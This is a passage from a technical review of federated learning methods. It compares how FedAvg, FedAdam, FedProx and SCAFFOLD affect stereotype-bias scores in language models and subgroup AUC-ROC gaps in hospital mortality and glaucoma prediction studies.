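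On both measures, 50% means no overall preference. Zhao and colleagues report the distance from 50, so a model that prefers the stereotype in 70% of pairs scores 20. These scores are not DP or EO gaps, because the model makes no decisions about people. A model can also reach 50% by favouring stereotypes about one group and rejecting those about another.

### FedAdam's lower bias scores

The table averages the published results over the four models. Each cell gives the distance from 50 on CrowS-Pairs, then on StereoSet. Before fine-tuning, the averages were 17.8 and 15.7.

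| Method | No biased party | One of three | Two of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 16.8 / 15.5 | 19.3 / 17.6 | 18.5 / 16.5 | 18.5 / 16.6 |
| FedAdam | 14.7 / 14.2 | 18.4 / 15.5 | 17.3 / 15.7 | 17.9 / 15.9 |
| FedProx | 17.7 / 15.2 | 19.6 / 18.0 | 19.2 / 17.5 | 18.8 / 16.8 |

Any two methods in the study can be compared 32 times, once for each combination of model, data and measure. FedAdam scored lower than FedAvg in 30 of these comparisons, by 1.2 points on average. Its advantage averaged 2.2 points for Gemma 2 and 0.5 for LLaMA 3. FedProx scored higher than FedAvg in 22 comparisons, by 0.4 points on average. Zhao and colleagues recommend FedAdam where bias matters and advise caution with FedProx.

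A difference of 1.2 points on CrowS-Pairs corresponds to about 18 of the 1,508 pairs. The paper does not report how much scores varied between seeds, so single differences are hard to interpret. However, 30 of the 32 comparisons differ in the same direction, which is unlikely to happen by chance alone, even though the comparisons share models and test sentences.

It is less clear why FedAdam scored lower. Zhao and colleagues suggest that its momentum tempers extreme updates from biased parties, but FedAdam's advantage was largest (1.7 points) when no party held biased text and smallest (0.7 points) when all three did. Drift is also an unlikely explanation, because FedAdam does not correct it and parties with the same kind of text should drift little.

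Faster training would explain why FedAdam produced a less biased model than FedAvg from clean text, but not why it also did so from biased text. With clean text, FedAdam reached 14.7 on CrowS-Pairs, the same as ordinary fine-tuning of all parameters without a federation, while FedAvg reached only 16.8. A faster method should also have absorbed more of the bias when all parties held biased text, but FedAdam ended at 17.9, compared with 18.5 for FedAvg and 19.2 for ordinary fine-tuning.

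FedAdam may also have lowered the bias scores by making the models slightly worse at language, as poorer predictions probably narrowed SCAFFOLD's gaps in 2023. A model that chose between sentences at random would score 50% on both measures and appear perfectly unbiased. StereoSet therefore includes a separate language-modelling score, which checks whether the model still prefers sensible words to unrelated ones. Zhao and colleagues report neither that score nor the models' accuracy on any task, so their results don't rule out this explanation.

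The server step size, which the paper does not give, could also have changed the ranking. With the usual settings, FedAdam's momentum in the first round is 0.1Δ, and the square root of its running squared change is 0.1|Δ|. Unless Δ is tiny, their ratio is about 1 or −1, so every parameter moves by roughly the server step size, however much the parties changed it. With only five rounds, the server step size largely determines how far the model moves.

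### Biased text at one party or spread across all

Under FedAvg, one biased party led to higher scores than three, for every model and on both measures, so the scores did not simply rise with the amount of biased text. Zhao and colleagues suggest that conflicting signals are hard for the model to reconcile. If differences between the parties cause the conflict, giving every party the same mixture of clean and biased text should lower the scores.

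The paper reports the opposite, that mixed data raised scores by 5% to 7% across all models and algorithms. Its tables contradict this for FedAdam, the only federated method with tabulated results for both arrangements. FedAdam's scores were lower with mixed data in all 16 comparisons, by 0.7 points on average. This fits the idea that heterogeneity adds a little to the measured bias, but it doesn't show whether correcting drift would remove that added bias.

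Zhao and colleagues also propose Bias-Aware Model Aggregation, in which the server tests each party's model on both benchmarks and gives less weight to more biased models. Each party's weight is proportional to exp(−λb), where b is a bias score based on how far its two benchmark scores are from 50, and λ sets the strength of the adjustment. When one of three parties was biased, this method lowered the scores by 1.3 to 1.8 points on average, depending on the optimiser and the measure.

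Two details may make this method look better than it is. The server chooses the weights using part of the same benchmarks later used to evaluate the model. The published formula for FedAvg also multiplies each party's change by its bias weight and its data share. For three equally large parties, these products add up to one third, so the model moves only a third as far per round. Since fine-tuning on this data raised the scores, moving less could lower them. Smaller steps cannot explain the improvement under FedAdam, whose steps depend little on the size of the average change.

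### Hospital deaths and a separately tuned SCAFFOLD

In *Protocol Choices Matter More Than the Aggregation Algorithm*, Tertulino, Alencar and Almeida predicted which patients would die in hospital. The model's inputs included age, sex, race or ethnicity, and 11 laboratory measurements from the first 24 hours. The researchers built two federations:

| | Care units | Hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | 12 units of one Boston hospital | 49 US hospitals |
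| Hospital stays | 475,570 | 99,987 |
| Share ending in death | 2.4% | 10.0% |
| Range of that share across parties | 0.3% to 20.3% | 5.3% to 17.5% |
| Largest party's share of stays | 78.7% | 5.5% |

They compared FedAvg, FedProx, SCAFFOLD, the three adaptive members of FedOpt, and FedCluster, a method that discards updates pointing in unusual directions. They did not include FedNova or Mime. They tuned each method's own settings on validation data and kept the model from its best validation round. They repeated the comparison with ten seeds, each dividing the patients differently into training, validation and test sets.

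Their main measure was AUC-ROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of deaths that a model flags against the share of survivors it wrongly flags, at every risk threshold. The area equals the probability that the model gives a random patient who died a higher risk than a random survivor, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Suppose a model gives two patients who died risks of 0.9 and 0.4, and three survivors risks of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. It ranks five of the six pairs of a death and a survivor correctly, so its AUC-ROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

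| Method | AUC-ROC, care units | AUC-ROC, hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| SCAFFOLD | 0.886 | 0.819 |
| FedProx | 0.877 | 0.815 |
| FedAvg | 0.874 | 0.813 |
| FedAdagrad | 0.878 | 0.812 |
| FedCluster | 0.867 | 0.812 |
| FedAdam | 0.876 | 0.810 |
| FedYogi | 0.876 | 0.810 |
| Centralised model, deaths given extra weight | 0.886 | 0.817 |
| Centralised model, no extra weight | 0.888 | 0.818 |

SCAFFOLD ranked first in every seed in both federations, and in 17 of 18 variants of the experiment, including some with partial participation. It matched the centralised model on the hospital data. On the care-unit data, it matched the centralised model that, like the federated methods, gave deaths extra weight, and scored 0.0015 below the centralised model that did not.

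SCAFFOLD took plain local steps with a tuned step size, while the other methods used Adam locally with a fixed step size. The researchers therefore added a control that combined FedAvg's averaging with plain, tuned local steps. The control reached 0.878 on the care units and 0.816 on the hospitals. SCAFFOLD beat it with all ten seeds in both federations, by an average of 0.008 and 0.004 respectively. Drift correction therefore accounted for 57% to 63% of SCAFFOLD's lead over FedAvg, and the change of local optimiser accounted for the rest.

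Tertulino and colleagues kept each method's best round, which hid a larger difference between the methods. On the care units, FedAvg peaked after about seven rounds and then declined, while SCAFFOLD peaked after about 41. If they had used the models from round 50, AUC-ROC would have been 0.084 lower for FedAvg and less than 0.013 lower for SCAFFOLD. Using validation data to choose the round can therefore offset much of the damage from long training under FedAvg in this federation. On the hospital data, the choice of round made almost no difference.

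### The hundredfold difference in step size

SCAFFOLD's best local step size was 0.01 for the care units and 1 for the hospitals, probably in large part because the number of local steps differed. The emergency department, by far the largest care unit, took more than 1,500 steps per round. The median hospital had 1,168 training records, so three passes in batches of 512 took about nine steps. The step size times the number of steps (ηK) is about 15 for the emergency department and 9 for the median hospital. These products are much closer than the step sizes, as one would expect if the error in the control variates grows with ηK.

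On the hospital data, tuning raised SCAFFOLD's AUC-ROC by 0.023 over a common default setting with a step size of 0.03. That gain is more than twice the difference between the best and worst methods in the main results, so with the default, SCAFFOLD would probably have come last instead of first. The comparison between tuned and default settings used only one seed.

SCAFFOLD also collapsed within three rounds on the care-unit data when the researchers used Adam for its local steps. Its correction, c − c_k, stays constant during a round. Adam divides each parameter's step by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients, so even a small constant correction can produce repeated steps in the same direction, each nearly as large as Adam's step size. With a step size of 0.001, 1,500 such steps could move a parameter by 1.5 in a single round.

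Other medical studies point to the same problem. In *OmniMed-FL* (2026), SCAFFOLD with AdamW, a variant of Adam, scored 0.070 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives every class equal weight. FedAvg scored 0.662, FedProx 0.737, and models that single parties trained alone 0.297. The paper attributes SCAFFOLD's low score to the combination with AdamW, not to SCAFFOLD itself. *Performance of federated versus centralized learning for mammography classification* ran SCAFFOLD without local momentum, to match how SCAFFOLD's control variates work.

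These results make it more likely that SCAFFOLD's poor accuracy in the 2023 income test came from its settings rather than an inherent flaw. Adam cannot have caused it, because Chang and Shokri used plain local steps. They took 32 steps of size 0.1, and the product, 3.2, is below both values in the hospital study. However, the networks, data and batch sizes differed too much to tell whether SCAFFOLD needed a smaller or larger step.

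### Better rankings for every group, similar gaps

The hospital study also reports AUC-ROC by patient group, averaged over the ten seeds. The columns headed "deaths" give the average number of deaths in the test data.

| Group | Care units: deaths | FedAvg | SCAFFOLD | Hospitals: deaths | FedAvg | SCAFFOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,031 | 0.876 | 0.887 | 934 | 0.810 | 0.816 |
| Men | 1,204 | 0.871 | 0.884 | 1,060 | 0.815 | 0.822 |
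| Under 65 | 780 | 0.894 | 0.908 | 684 | 0.833 | 0.839 |
| 65 or older | 1,455 | 0.821 | 0.837 | 1,311 | 0.781 | 0.788 |
| White | 1,413 | 0.860 | 0.871 | 1,545 | 0.815 | 0.818 |
| Black | 222 | 0.867 | 0.882 | 225 | 0.807 | 0.815 |
| Hispanic | 66 | 0.853 | 0.906 | 79 | 0.817 | 0.828 |
| Asian | 85 | 0.831 | 0.847 | 35 | 0.791 | 0.800 |
| Other or unknown | 450 | 0.901 | 0.910 | 110 | 0.837 | 0.846 |

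SCAFFOLD did better than FedAvg in every group. Tertulino and colleagues conclude that its advantage did not come at any group's expense, which is true of these averages. But the gap between two groups shrinks only if the worse-off group gains more. On the care units, patients under 65 gained 0.014 and older patients 0.016, so the gap by age shrank by just 0.002.

The paper does not list the gaps, but they follow from its subgroup results:

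| Difference in AUC-ROC | Care units: FedAvg | SCAFFOLD | Hospitals: FedAvg | SCAFFOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between women and men | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| Between age groups | 0.073 | 0.071 | 0.052 | 0.051 |
| Between best and worst racial groups | 0.070 | 0.063 | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| The same, without "other or unknown" | 0.036 | 0.059 | 0.026 | 0.028 |

The gaps by sex and age barely changed. The racial gap on the care units narrowed from 0.070 to 0.063 if "other or unknown" counts as a group, but widened from 0.036 to 0.059 if it does not. It widened because AUC-ROC rose by 0.053 for Hispanic patients and by no more than 0.016 for any other group.

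That jump was measured on about 66 deaths per test set. With so few deaths, the standard error of an AUC-ROC is about 0.03 by a standard approximation, and it is nearly 0.05 for the 35 deaths among Asian patients in the hospital data. Testing both methods on the same patients and averaging over ten seeds reduces the uncertainty in the comparison, but the paper gives no spread for the groups. The researchers call their fairness analysis purely descriptive and warn that some groups had few deaths.

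The older patients' lower score may have little to do with federated training. Age is a strong predictor of death, and the researchers note that lower scores for older patients are common in such cases. They do not give the centralised model's results by group, so we cannot calculate how much of any gap came from the training method. But SCAFFOLD closed nearly all of the difference in overall AUC-ROC between FedAvg and the centralised model while hardly changing the age gap.

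The subgroup results pool test patients from all parties, so they do not show gaps within individual hospitals. Differences between parties were larger than most differences between groups. SCAFFOLD's AUC-ROC ranged from 0.776 in the surgical intensive care unit to 0.893 on a medical ward, and from 0.772 to 0.871 across the 49 hospitals. Local fine-tuning for one more pass over each care unit's own data narrowed the differences between methods, leaving all seven within 0.006 of each other.

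### Equal rankings can produce unequal decisions

AUC-ROC depends only on how a model orders patients within a group, whereas DP and EO gaps depend on who crosses a decision threshold. Suppose a model gives a risk of 0.6 to every man who dies and 0.3 to every man who survives, but 0.4 and 0.1 to the corresponding women. It ranks patients perfectly within each sex, so the AUC-ROC is 1 for both. But if doctors give extra care to everyone with a risk above 0.5, every man who would otherwise die gets it and no woman does, so the EO gap is 1, the largest possible.

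A milder version of this occurred in the 2023 income test. Chang and Shokri found almost no difference between the ROC curves for men and women, although FedAvg's EO gap by sex was 0.198. They attribute this mismatch to imbalance in the data, which can make ROC curves misleading. A simpler explanation is that the model may give women lower scores, so a single cut-off would correspond to a different point on each group's curve, even when the curves coincide.

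AUC-ROC reveals little about a model's decisions, and the hospital study contains an extreme example. In one version, the parties added artificial records of deaths to balance their training data. FedAdagrad then had an AUC-ROC of 0.820 on the care units, but at a threshold of 0.5 it classified 84% of the patients as deaths, when only about 2% died. Platt scaling could correct such risks by fitting a simple curve from the model's risks to the observed death rates. A single curve for all patients keeps their order, and therefore AUC-ROC, unchanged, but it can change how many people from each group cross a threshold. The researchers would have had to choose a threshold and compare the groups there to find out whether SCAFFOLD changed the DP or EO gap.

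In *FairFedMed*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) report both kinds of measure for models that detect glaucoma, an eye disease, in images from 16,681 patients divided among three simulated sites. PromptFL trains only a small text prompt for an existing image model, while their own method, FairLoRA, trains some additional parameters separately for each demographic group. The table shows the results by race at the second site. The equal opportunity gap is the part of the EO gap that concerns people with glaucoma.

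| Measure | PromptFL | FairLoRA |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, Asian patients | 0.763 | 0.805 |
| AUC, Black patients | 0.701 | 0.727 |
| AUC, White patients | 0.731 | 0.812 |
| Equal opportunity gap | 0.150 | 0.198 |
| DP gap | 0.042 | 0.180 |

Every group's AUC rose, but the difference between the best and worst groups grew from 0.062 to 0.085, and both decision gaps widened. *FairFedMed* does not test any of the five later optimisers, so it cannot show whether drift correction has this effect.

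Other recent comparisons of optimisers measure differences between parties rather than between demographic groups. In *HIV-PrivFed*, Rahman, Adarbah and colleagues (2026) predicted HIV infection among men who have sex with men in 13 European cities. Federated training reached an AUC-ROC of 0.607, compared with 0.565 when each city trained on its own data. They audited gaps between cities, but the estimates for individual cities were very uncertain. Amed and colleagues found that states with few loans benefited most from joining the federation, but did not compare borrowers by sex or race.
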